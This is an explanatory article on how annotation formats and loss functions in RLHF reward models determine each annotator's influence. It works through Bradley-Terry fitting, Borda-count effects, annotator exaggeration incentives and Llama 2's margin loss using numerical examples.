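# How annotation response formats set each annotator's weight in reward models

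## What an annotator's weight in a reward model means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on the judgments of human annotators, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Annotators often disagree, and one number per response cannot match all of their judgments. How training resolves the disagreement depends largely on the response format and the loss. The response format is the set of answers an annotator may give, such as A or B, four levels of preference, or a score from 1 to 5. The loss is the function that turns each answer into a penalty for training to reduce. These two choices do much to determine how strongly each annotator's judgment counts, usually without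 anyone having decided how strongly it should.

### From judgments to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and AI judges supply much of the preference data that people once supplied. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their own human preference data as a competitive advantage. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so what outsiders know about response formats comes from a fairly small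 number of public datasets and technical reports.

In the most common set-up an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the scores of responses X and Y are r(X) and r(Y), the model gives the probability that a judge picks X as

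P(X over Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))) = sigma(r(X) − r(Y)),

where sigma(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Write d for the reward gap, the score of one response minus the score of the other. When d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss on that comparison is

−log sigma(d).

At d = 0 the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 at d = 2, where the reward model scores the annotator's choice well above the alternative, and rises to 2.13 at d = −2, where it scores that choice equally far below. The steepness of the loss, 1 − sigma(d), determines how strongly one label pushes the gap towards the annotator's choice. It is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.12 at d = 2 and 0.88 at d = −2, so a label that the model already predicts well has little further effect.

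Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing in these formulas. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so the scores have no natural zero. They do have a unit, which is defined by choice frequency. A gap of 1 means the model predicts that 73% of judgments will favor the higher-scored response.

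The size of the reward gap between two responses, X and Y, affects how often the language model writes each one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective for the last training step, which is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(beta × r), where r is its reward and beta sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. The odds of X against Y then change by a factor of exp(beta × d), where d is X's reward minus Y's. If the original model was equally likely to write X or Y, and beta × d = 2, the trained model writes X in 88% of the cases where it writes either. If beta × d = −2, it writes Y in 88% of them. A small reward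 gap can therefore change behaviour a lot if beta is high, and the sign of the gap determines which response training makes more likely relative to the other.

The loss does not depend on who gave each label. Raj (2026) writes in *PEBS*, a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, that the standard pooled objective "drops the annotator index". Ten thousand people who label one comparison each produce the same loss as ten people who label a thousand each, as long as the labels are the same.

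Halpern and colleagues link the practice to the assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared truth. This seems about right for some tasks. If two people disagree about whether a proof contains an error, one of them is wrong, and more labels will tend to settle the question. The assumption looks much worse when two people disagree about how blunt a reply should be, since both may have reported their preferences perfectly. More labels will then give a more exact measure of the split but won't remove it, and the fitted score is a compromise between people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference". The sampling scheme, the model of how people label and the loss function together amount to a rule for combining preferences.

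One way to see what gets combined is to give every annotator a separate utility, a number for how good a response is by that person's lights. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) has such a set-up. Each annotator's utilities, plus random noise, produce a probability of choosing one response over the other, and the average of these probabilities over all annotators is the pooled win probability to which the reward model is then fitted. So the averaging happens after each person's utility gap has passed through the logistic function. A preference that was already near-certain could grow tenfold and hardly move the average. (In a real dataset the average runs over labels, so pooled training follows label frequencies and someone who labels more counts for more.)

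### Why utilities cannot simply be added

People's utilities have no shared unit, which is a problem for averaging them directly, even though that would seem more natural. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for the three drinks describe the same person as utilities of 30, 20 and 0. Both sets imply the same choices between sure options, and the same choices between gambles if the person maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states more generally that, without comparisons between people, each person's utility function is unique only up to scaling and shifting, and both may differ from person to person.

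If one person's utilities all go up by 5, every option's total goes up by 5 and the ranking stays the same. But multiplying one person's utilities can change the ranking. Suppose one person prefers X to Y by 1 and another prefers Y to X by 3. The sum favours Y by 2. If the first person's utilities are multiplied by ten, the sum favours X by 7, although neither person would now choose differently. As Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adding utilities requires that differences be comparable between people, and hence that everyone's utilities be in the same units, but it does not require comparable zero points.

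The economist John Harsanyi had also supplied the best-known argument for using a sum at all, in Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, restates the result. Suppose that each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, that an observer who ranks outcomes for society does so too, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then the observer's utility W must have the form

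W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_n u_n + b,

with u_i the utility of person i, a_i that person's weight and b a constant.

The theorem gives a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. It also shows that choosing units amounts to choosing weights. If we replace u_1 with v_1 = 10 u_1, the weight on v_1 must be a_1/10 to preserve the observer's ranking. If everyone's weight is instead fixed at 1, switching from u_1 to v_1 makes person 1 count ten times as much. Only the product of weight and unit affects the ranking, so "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

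Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem on similar grounds, because its weights depend on the utility functions you start from, whereas utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight whatever their utilities are. Mongin answers this with a version in which a single set of weights applies to every possible combination of utility functions. The answer seems right, but it does not establish a unit of utility. With the weights fixed, multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies that person's influence by ten, so the units must already have a meaning.

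Whether comparisons of preference strength between people can mean anything is an old dispute. Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities all the time, as when someone with a spare concert ticket gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He granted that such comparisons go wrong, especially between people from different cultures or social backgrounds, but denied that this makes them meaningless. A more mechanical approach gives everyone's best option the same number and everyone's worst option the same lower number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would then count as equally well off when each has their favourite meal. If there are only two options, everyone who is not indifferent also has the same gap between them, so the numbers no longer reflect how strongly each person prefers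 one to the other. A rating scale with fixed ends can have a similar effect if annotators use the whole scale.

The Bradley-Terry model has a unit, but consistency of choice doesn't reliably show whose preference is stronger, because people may differ in how noisy their choices are. A person may choose consistently because their preference is strong or because their choices have little noise. Multiplying both a person's utility gap and their noise by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model with the same problem. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options at a speed v, the utility difference, and decides when the evidence reaches a threshold b. The chance of choosing the better option is sigma(2bv). A cautious person with a mild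 preference (b = 2, v = 1) and a hasty person with a strong one (b = 1, v = 2) both choose the better option with probability sigma(4), so their choices can't distinguish them.

Response times add information because people decide faster when their preferences are strong. Echenique and colleagues show that choices and response times together can recover the average utility difference even when every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They have to assume that all annotators share the same threshold, which corresponds to a common noise level in the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption supplies the common unit. Standard preference datasets for language models also do not log response times.

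### Annotator weight and its sources

For comparing formats, an annotator's weight is how far that person's answers move the fitted reward gap, relative to another person's answers. This definition does not assume that anyone's utility can be measured, and a person who cares very little can still have a large weight.

For a single pair of responses the sources of weight can be written down exactly. Let annotator i give n_i answers, let a be any one answer, and let L(d, a) be the loss on that answer when the reward gap is d. If d is free to take any value and the loss is smooth, training stops where the slopes cancel:

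sum over all annotators i, and over each one's n_i answers a, of L′(d, a) = 0.

A person's influence can enter this equation in three places. The first is n_i, the number of labels they give. Someone who judges 300 comparisons contributes to the reward model's loss about ten times as often as someone who judges 30 of the same kind. Developers could correct for this by dividing each person's loss by n_i, but only if the dataset records who gave each label, which large datasets often don't. The correction is the same for any response format.

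The second place is L itself, meaning how the format and its loss code each answer. Offering more answers does not by itself change anyone's weight. Lambert describes early work in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale and developers then reduced the mark to a binary choice before training the reward model. An annotator who chose the far end of the scale therefore had the same influence per label as one who stayed near the middle. A different loss on the same marks could have given the first annotator several times the influence of the second.

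Finally, the answer a depends on scale use, a person's habit of spreading answers widely or narrowly, or of placing them high or low. Raj finds that annotators who score responses from 0 to 100 differ in this way, and models each one with a personal slope, the number of points by which that person's score rises when the reward model's score rises by one unit. If two people have slopes of 10 and 40, the second reports a 40-point difference where the first reports 10. If the loss uses the raw points, the second person has more influence on every comparison only because they spread their scores more widely. Under a forced choice between two responses, this habit has no effect because annotators don't give points.

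How responses are coded determines how much an annotator's use of the scale can matter, and the two are hard to assess separately. The coding also determines whether annotators can move the result by exaggerating their preferences. A person with strong feelings, a person who habitually answers in extremes and a person who wants to sway the result may all give one response 100 and the other 0, so their answers look identical in the data. Some rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, but an ordinary training loss does not guarantee this.

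### Three annotators and two responses

We can use a small example to compare formats on the same preferences. Annotators A, B and C judge two responses, X and Y, to one prompt, and each supplies the same number of labels. Their utilities are as follows.

| Annotator | Prefers | Utility of X minus utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | +4 |
| B | Y | −1 |
| C | Y | −1 |

Suppose one annotator prefers X to Y by 4 units of utility, and two annotators prefer Y to X by 1 unit each. The utility gaps sum to 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 in favour of X, but the majority prefers Y. Let d be the reward model's score for X minus its score for Y. The model's ranking matches the sum if d is positive and the majority if d is negative.

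The table assumes a common unit of utility, which no real dataset supplies. A real dataset would show that A chose X while B and C chose Y, perhaps with A's choice marked "significantly better" or scored 90 points against 20. None of that establishes that A's preference is four times as strong as B's. The result of the sum also depends on the assumed unit. Measuring A's utility in a unit twice as large shrinks the gap to 2 and makes the sum zero. In a unit four times as large, the gap is 1 and the sum favours Y, though A's choices remain the same. A utilitarian who accepts the numbers in the table therefore has reason to call a negative d a mistake, but someone who thinks such comparisons between people are meaningless does not.

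## Forced choice between two responses

An annotator making a forced choice cannot report how much better the preferred response is. The two best-known reward models trained on such choices date from 2022. OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and Anthropic the other from its dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Annotators in both projects gave more information than a choice, but the developers reduced it to choices between two responses before computing the loss.

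### What the early interfaces collected

OpenAI had set the pattern two years earlier with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which gathered about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. Confidence isn't quite the same as strength of preference, because a reader can be certain that one summary is slightly better. The ratings still carried information, since low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, though leaving them out made it worse.

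Stiennon and colleagues also adjusted for differences in how annotators used the confidence scale, but only when choosing between candidate reward models. For each annotator, they worked out the confidence level above which that person's choices should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time, and they kept only the comparisons above that threshold. The training loss did not use the confidence marks, so it needed no such adjustment.

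Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked them. The developers split each ranking into pairs, dropped the ties, and applied the ordinary loss −log sigma(d) to the rest. A pair rated 7 and 2 therefore produced the same label as a pair rated 5 and 4. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, but the loss formula divides by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses does not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

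In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. The crowdworkers could also indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers used preference strength only to exclude comparisons marked with the weakest available strength, and treated all the others as binary and equally weighted. A comparison marked one step above the weakest strength therefore counted as much as one marked with the strongest.

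According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), researchers reduce rankings to pairs of chosen and rejected responses because the resulting data are easy to optimise. Nobody seems to have chosen the format for its effect on annotators' relative influence. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface alter people's answers. Later systems, including Llama 2, used labels for preference strength in the loss.

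### How far one label can move the reward gap

Let d again be X's score minus Y's. A label for X pushes d upwards with strength 1 − sigma(d), the steepness of the loss. This strength never exceeds 1, however much the annotator cares, so a binary label has bounded influence.

If several labels concern the same pair, training balances their pushes. Let p be the share of labels that favour X. The average loss is

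−p log sigma(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − sigma(d)),

and its slope with respect to d is sigma(d) − p. The slope is zero when sigma(d) = p, so

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fitted reward gap, d, is the log-odds of the share of pooled labels that favor one response. An even split gives d = 0, a 73% share gives 1, and a 90% share gives 2.2. If the labels are unanimous, d has no finite solution and keeps growing until something stops it, such as a penalty on large scores or a limit of one pass through the data.

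If one label in a hundred switches from Y to X, X's fitted reward relative to Y's rises by 0.04 when the labels are split about evenly, and by 0.12 when about 90% already favor X. The size of the change depends on how everyone else answered. One person can outweigh another on the same pair only by supplying more labels, which can matter a lot in practice. Bai and colleagues found that their most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 people, supplied about 80% of their data, or 4% each on average.

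Real datasets rarely contain many labels for one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. The share for a single pair is then 0 or 1, and labels are pooled across similar pairs because a neural network tends to give similar responses similar scores. The formula still seems to describe trained reward models fairly well. Bai and colleagues checked, on comparisons held out of training, how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response at each size of score gap. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the frequencies were very close to sigma(d). A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

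Typical reward gaps are not large. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 in annotators' preferences and a reward gap of about 1.6.

### The same three preferences with and without noise

In the running example, annotator A prefers X to Y by 4 units of utility, while B and C each prefer Y to X by 1. Suppose first that everyone always picks their favourite. X gets 1/3 of the choices, so d = log(1/2) = −0.69 and Y wins. The result would be the same however strongly A preferred X.

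Now suppose choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each person's own utility gap in place of the reward gap. A picks X with probability sigma(4) = 0.98, and B and C each pick X with probability sigma(−1) = 0.27. The average share for X is 0.507, so d = 0.03 and X barely wins.

Nobody stated how strong their preference was in either case. Strength affects the second result only through how consistently each person chooses. A picks X 98 times in 100, while B and C each pick Y only 73 times and so add 27 choices each to the total for X, which A prefers. In a real dataset, each person's hundred choices would be spread over similar pairs, such as a blunt reply against a flattering one.

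This channel can have only a small effect, because even if A picked X every time, the share would rise only to 0.513 and d to 0.05. The sum of utilities favours X once A's gap exceeds 2, but the fitted reward favours X only when the gap exceeds about 3.2.

The result also depends on the overall amount of noise. In the next table, the three preferences stay in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, and only their size relative to the noise changes.

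| How the annotators choose | A picks X | B and C each pick X | Pooled share for X | Fitted gap d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps half as large relative to the noise | 88% | 38% | 0.545 | +0.18 |
| Gaps as given | 98% | 27% | 0.507 | +0.03 |
| Gaps twice as large relative to the noise | nearly 100% | 12% | 0.413 | −0.35 |
| Always the favourite | 100% | 0% | 0.333 | −0.69 |

When the noise is large, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, sigma(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, and the fitted gap is close to the average of the individual gaps. Pooled training then approximates the sum of utilities. As the noise shrinks, each person's choice probability approaches 0 or 1 and training approximates a majority vote. Increasing all three gaps by a tenth is enough to make Y win.

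Forced choice measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in people's choices, even though that noise can come from haste as well as from near-indifference. A developer who trains annotators to read more carefully will get better labels but will also unintentionally move the aggregation rule away from the sum and towards the majority.

Under Anthropic's filter, intensity would also affect the result by determining which labels are kept. If a gap of 1 falls within the weakest strength level, the filter removes the labels from B and C, leaving only A's, and X wins unanimously. If it falls just above that level, all three labels count equally and Y wins.

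### What changes with more than two responses

The label-share formula is exact for a pair on its own. With three or more responses, the gaps constrain each other, because the gap from X to Z must equal the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example where no set of scores fits every pair. Two thirds of choices favour the first response over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Fitted separately, each pair would have a gap of log 2, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

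At the optimum, however, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. This follows from adding the slopes over all the pairs that contain the response. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so responses with higher average win rates must get higher scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which they define as the average probability that a response beats another from the set. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every candidate that a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

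The Borda count can rank responses differently from the sum of utilities, even when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher sum. Suppose three new annotators, P, Q and R, compare four responses two at a time and always pick the one they prefer.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Q's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
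| Sum of utilities | 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Comparisons won, out of 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Y has the highest sum, and two of the three annotators prefer it to each alternative. But X wins more comparisons overall, because all three prefer it to Z and W. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these 18 comparisons puts X above Y by about 0.44. The model predicts that 61% of people would choose X over Y, although only one of the three annotators did. If the developers had collected comparisons of X and Y alone, the model would have put X below Y by 0.69.

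Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive a formula that explains P's extra influence. A response's Borda count equals its average percentile across the annotators' rankings of the available responses, so it depends on ranks rather than utilities. P places Z and W between X and Y and so ranks X three places above Y, while Q and R each rank Y one place above X. On this pair P counts three times as much as Q, although the utility gap between X and Y is 1 for both.

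Rank distance has some merit as a measure of strength, since people who can fit many responses between two others often do care more about the difference. But it also depends on which responses are in the pool. If Z and W were near-copies of each other, P would gain two ranks from what is effectively one alternative. Whoever chooses the responses to compare therefore also sets annotator weights.

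InstructGPT's data come closest to the conditions of the theorem, because each annotator compared every pair within a set of four to nine responses. Stiennon and colleagues drew their pairs from a changing mix of models without a systematic sampling plan, so for data like theirs the Borda count is at best an approximation.

A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates how large the departure from average utility can be. Responses are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable, which can be read as two equally large groups of annotators, makes the utility 2a for one half and 0 for the other, so the average is still a. The response at 1 is the best on average, but its Borda count works out at 0.55, the same as that of the response at 0.45. An uncontroversial response just below 0.8 has a Borda count of nearly 0.9. The scores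 that the researchers fitted to such comparisons closely followed the Borda count, so the response at 1 received a middling score even though half the annotators valued it most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% always choose other content, the fitted gap for that pair is −1.39, whether the grant is a minor convenience to the remaining 20% or they could not afford college without it. A better algorithm cannot fix this in general from the same data, because very different utilities can produce identical choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which response has the higher average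 utility.

Under mild conditions, the ranking fitted from comparisons still matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from that average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. This may be roughly true of careless errors, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant case, where the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content. Giving extreme preferences less weight also isn't always a fault, because, as the researchers note, a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

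Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment on Anthropic's data is weaker evidence for the Borda count specifically. Crowdworkers had judged about half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the criterion behind each label. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, one trained only on harmlessness did so for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. Pooling the data produced a compromise between the two standards, but many other averaging rules would also have produced a result between 4% and 52%.

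### A model that acts like a randomly drawn annotator

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the pooled result in terms of what each person gets from the deployed model. They represent each response by a fixed list of numerical features, which the reward model also uses, and assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ from person to person. They also assume that training comparisons and deployment choices have the same distribution, and that the deployed model picks X over Y with probability sigma(d).

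Under these assumptions, they prove that the trained model gives everyone the same expected utility as a lottery. For each choice, the lottery draws an annotator at random from those who label that kind of comparison, and that person decides. In the running example without noise, the lottery picks X one time in three, and so does a model with d = −0.69.

The equivalence concerns totals, so individual choices can differ. In the cycle of three responses, the lottery follows the two-thirds majority on each pair, while the model chooses either response with equal probability. Everyone is equally well off under both, because each person's gains on one pair are offset by losses on the others. Linear utilities matter here because training matches the labels only on averages of the features. As Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge, the equivalence can fail for people who care about something the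 features leave out.

The assumption that the distributions match also seems optimistic. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards responses that score higher than those in the training data, and Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became unreliable when training pushed scores much higher.

A lottery of this kind gives annotators no reason to lie, because an annotator's answer matters only if they are drawn, in which case they want their favourite to win. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the pooled training is strategyproof when labels are deterministic, meaning that each annotator always picks the response to which they assign the higher utility.

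This is compatible with the result on Borda counts, even though voters can manipulate the Borda rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose Q pretends to like X least. X then wins only 5 comparisons while Y still wins 6, so Y gets the highest fitted score. If the deployed model always gives the top-scoring response, Q gets Y instead of X and gains 1 unit of utility. But if the model chooses between random pairs with probability sigma(d), Q's lie also makes it choose Z and W over X more often, and Q's average gain per choice, measured against a coin flip, falls from 0.50 to 0.33 units.

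Whether forced choice rewards dishonesty thus depends partly on the later training step. Under the standard objective, a language model that was equally likely to write X or Y before training picks X over Y with probability sigma(beta × d) afterwards. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the equivalent of beta = 1. If beta is much larger, meaning that training favours reward more strongly, the model almost always writes the top-scoring response, and annotators again have an incentive to misreport their rankings.

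Annotators can also gain influence when their choices are noisy. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider annotators who choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities and each supply a fixed share of the labels on every kind of comparison. They call an annotator truthful if their choices are exactly as noisy as their real utilities imply. Training is then no longer strategyproof. Any annotator can get a better result by acting as if all their preferences were stronger than they are, and exaggerating further always helps a little more.

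An annotator whose real gap between X and Y is 1, and who answers truthfully, chooses X 73% of the time, which is 23 percentage points above an even split. Always choosing X raises that margin to 50 points and multiplies the annotator's pull on the pooled share by about 2.2. For an annotator with a gap of 4, always choosing X raises the share only from 98% to 100%, and the pull grows by 4%. People with mild preferences therefore gain the most influence by exaggerating, though no one can exaggerate beyond one full label per comparison.

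It is a little odd to call it manipulation when an annotator always picks the response they prefer. The task is to pick the better response, so that annotator is answering honestly, perhaps after an extra minute of thought. In the running example, if B alone starts picking Y every time, the share for X falls from 0.507 to 0.417 and Y wins. If all three annotators always pick their preferred response, the share falls to 1/3 and d returns to −0.69. A can do little to offset B's change because A already picks X 98% of the time.

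## Llama 2's four strength levels and its margin loss

Under a forced choice, the strength of a preference affects the reward model only through how consistently people choose. In 2023, Meta used strength more directly for Llama 2, a family of openly released language models. It asked annotators to rate how much better their chosen response was and included these ratings in the reward model's loss.

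### How Meta collected the labels

In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two different variants of the model. They then rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". They could not declare a tie, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to pick a response. The weakest label covers both a tiny preference and doubt about which response is better.

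Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 to about 249,000 comparisons. Annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each, partly because the two aims can conflict.

Over time, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose steeply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the models, which made their responses harder to tell apart. A strength label therefore depends on the pair of responses as well as the annotator. Meta also added annotators during the project, so someone who joined late would have used weaker labels on average than someone who started early, even if their labeling habits were identical.

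### The margin and its unit

Meta's researchers changed the ordinary loss to

−log sigma(d − m),

where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is the margin, a number that depends on the strength label. They tried a large set of margins (3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest) and a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0). With m = 3, the chosen response needs a lead of 3 before the loss falls to 0.69, its value for an ordinary comparison at d = 0. With no lead at all, the loss is 3.05.

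The loss keeps falling as the gap d rises past the margin m, so even a "slightly better" label pushes d upwards at every value. An annotator who thinks X is only slightly better than Y has no way to signal that the gap is too large when the reward model already scores X far above Y.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) contains a result that helps interpret the numbers 3, 2 and 1. If a judge perceives each response's score plus random noise of the kind that produces Bradley-Terry choices, then sigma(d − m) is the probability that the perceived gap exceeds m. The margin loss thus treats "significantly better" from any annotator as a report that the perceived gap exceeded 3, in units of choice noise. But one annotator may say "significantly better" whenever the perceived gap passes 1, while another waits until it passes 5. Both labels enter the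 loss with a margin of 3, so the loss assumes a common unit that Meta did not measure.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that Meta set these margins by hand, without a model of how people assign labels. The perceived-gap interpretation doesn't fully answer this objection, because the labels overlap under it, since any gap that exceeds 3 also exceeds 1. As a result, the probabilities of the eight possible answers (four labels in each direction) add up to 1.87 instead of 1 at d = 0.

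Afsharrad and colleagues also trained a reward model with the margin loss on HelpSteer2, a dataset with similar strength labels. Cut-offs fitted to the model's reward gaps after training predicted the exact label, out of seven, for only 16% of 448 held-out comparisons. A model that learned its cut-offs during training predicted the exact label for 30%.

### How much more a strong label counts

Touvron and colleagues discuss how the margin affects accuracy. Its effect on annotator weight can be derived from their published loss. Let d again be X's score minus Y's. A label for X with margin m pushes d up with strength sigma(m − d), the steepness of the loss. A label for Y with the same margin pushes d down with strength sigma(m + d). At d = 0, both strengths equal sigma(m).

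Suppose n_X labels favour X with margin m_X, and n_Y labels favour Y with margin m_Y. The total loss is convex in d, so its minimum lies on whichever side of zero has the stronger push at d = 0. X therefore wins exactly when

n_X sigma(m_X) > n_Y sigma(m_Y).

| Strength label | Large margin | Push at d = 0 | Small margin | Push at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.73 |
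| Better | 2 | 0.88 | 2/3 | 0.66 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.73 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the large margins, a "significantly better" label counts 1.9 times as much as a "negligibly better" one in deciding the winner, and 1.3 times as much as a "slightly better" one. Ten of the strongest labels narrowly outweigh nineteen of the weakest, by 9.53 to 9.50, but not twenty. With the small margins, the strongest label counts only about 1.5 times as much as the weakest.

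Even far larger margins wouldn't change this much. A label's push stays below 1, as it does under forced choice, and the weakest label already has a push of 0.5, so no margin can make one label outweigh two on the other side. Strength labels change which response wins only when the annotators are fairly evenly divided. A minority that always says "significantly better" needs about 34% of the labels to beat a majority that says "negligibly better", and about 43% to beat one that says "slightly better".

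If one annotator prefers X and one prefers Y, the two pushes balance at

d = (m_X − m_Y) / 2.

When both annotators say "slightly better", d = 0. If the one who prefers X switches to "significantly better", d rises to 1. If the other then does the same, d returns to 0. For an evenly divided pair like this one, the loss works much like adding up the stated strengths.

It works differently in the running example, where A prefers X by 4 units of utility and B and C each prefer Y by 1. Suppose all three always choose their favourite, A says "significantly better", and B and C say "slightly better". With the large margins, the pushes balance when sigma(3 − d) = 2 sigma(1 + d), which gives d ≈ −1.03. Y still wins, and by more than the 0.69 it wins by under binary labels. The stated margins add up in X's favour (3 − 1 − 1 = 1), but the loss doesn't add them. (With the small margins d is −0.66, so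 Y's lead is slightly smaller than under binary labels.)

| A's label for X | B's and C's labels for Y | Fitted gap d |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Choice only | −0.69 |
| Significantly better | Negligibly better | −0.09 |
| Significantly better | Slightly better | −1.03 |
| Slightly better | Slightly better | −1.20 |
| Significantly better | Significantly better | −3.00 |

Exaggeration always moves the fitted gap, d, towards the exaggerator's choice, but it helps B and C far more than A. If A had a mild preference and said "significantly better" instead of "slightly better", d would rise only from −1.20 to −1.03, because the gap goes against A's label, which therefore already pushes almost as hard as it can. If B alone makes the same switch while A says "significantly better", d falls from −1.03 to −2.02. Meta introduced the format to record strong preferences, but a lone dissenter with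 a strong preference gains little from it, while members of the majority can use it to greatly widen their lead.

### Wider gaps and Meta's own test

When everyone uses the strongest label, the relative weights are equal again, but Y leads by 3.00 instead of 0.69. Margins widen the gap even when all the labels on a pair are the same. The next table gives the fitted gap for different divisions of opinion.

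| Share of labels for X | No margin | All "slightly better" (m = 1) | All "significantly better" (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| Two thirds | 0.69 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

The gap then no longer reflects how often people choose each response. If two thirds of labels favour X and every label is marked "significantly better", sigma(d) predicts that 95% of people would choose X.

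Touvron and colleagues saw something similar in trained reward models. The margin pushed test-set scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. A plausible explanation is that, as in the calculation, a large margin turns even a narrow majority into a wide gap, though a real network could produce the same pattern in other ways.

The Llama 2 paper also reports how often helpfulness reward models trained with and without a margin gave the higher score to the response the annotator had chosen.

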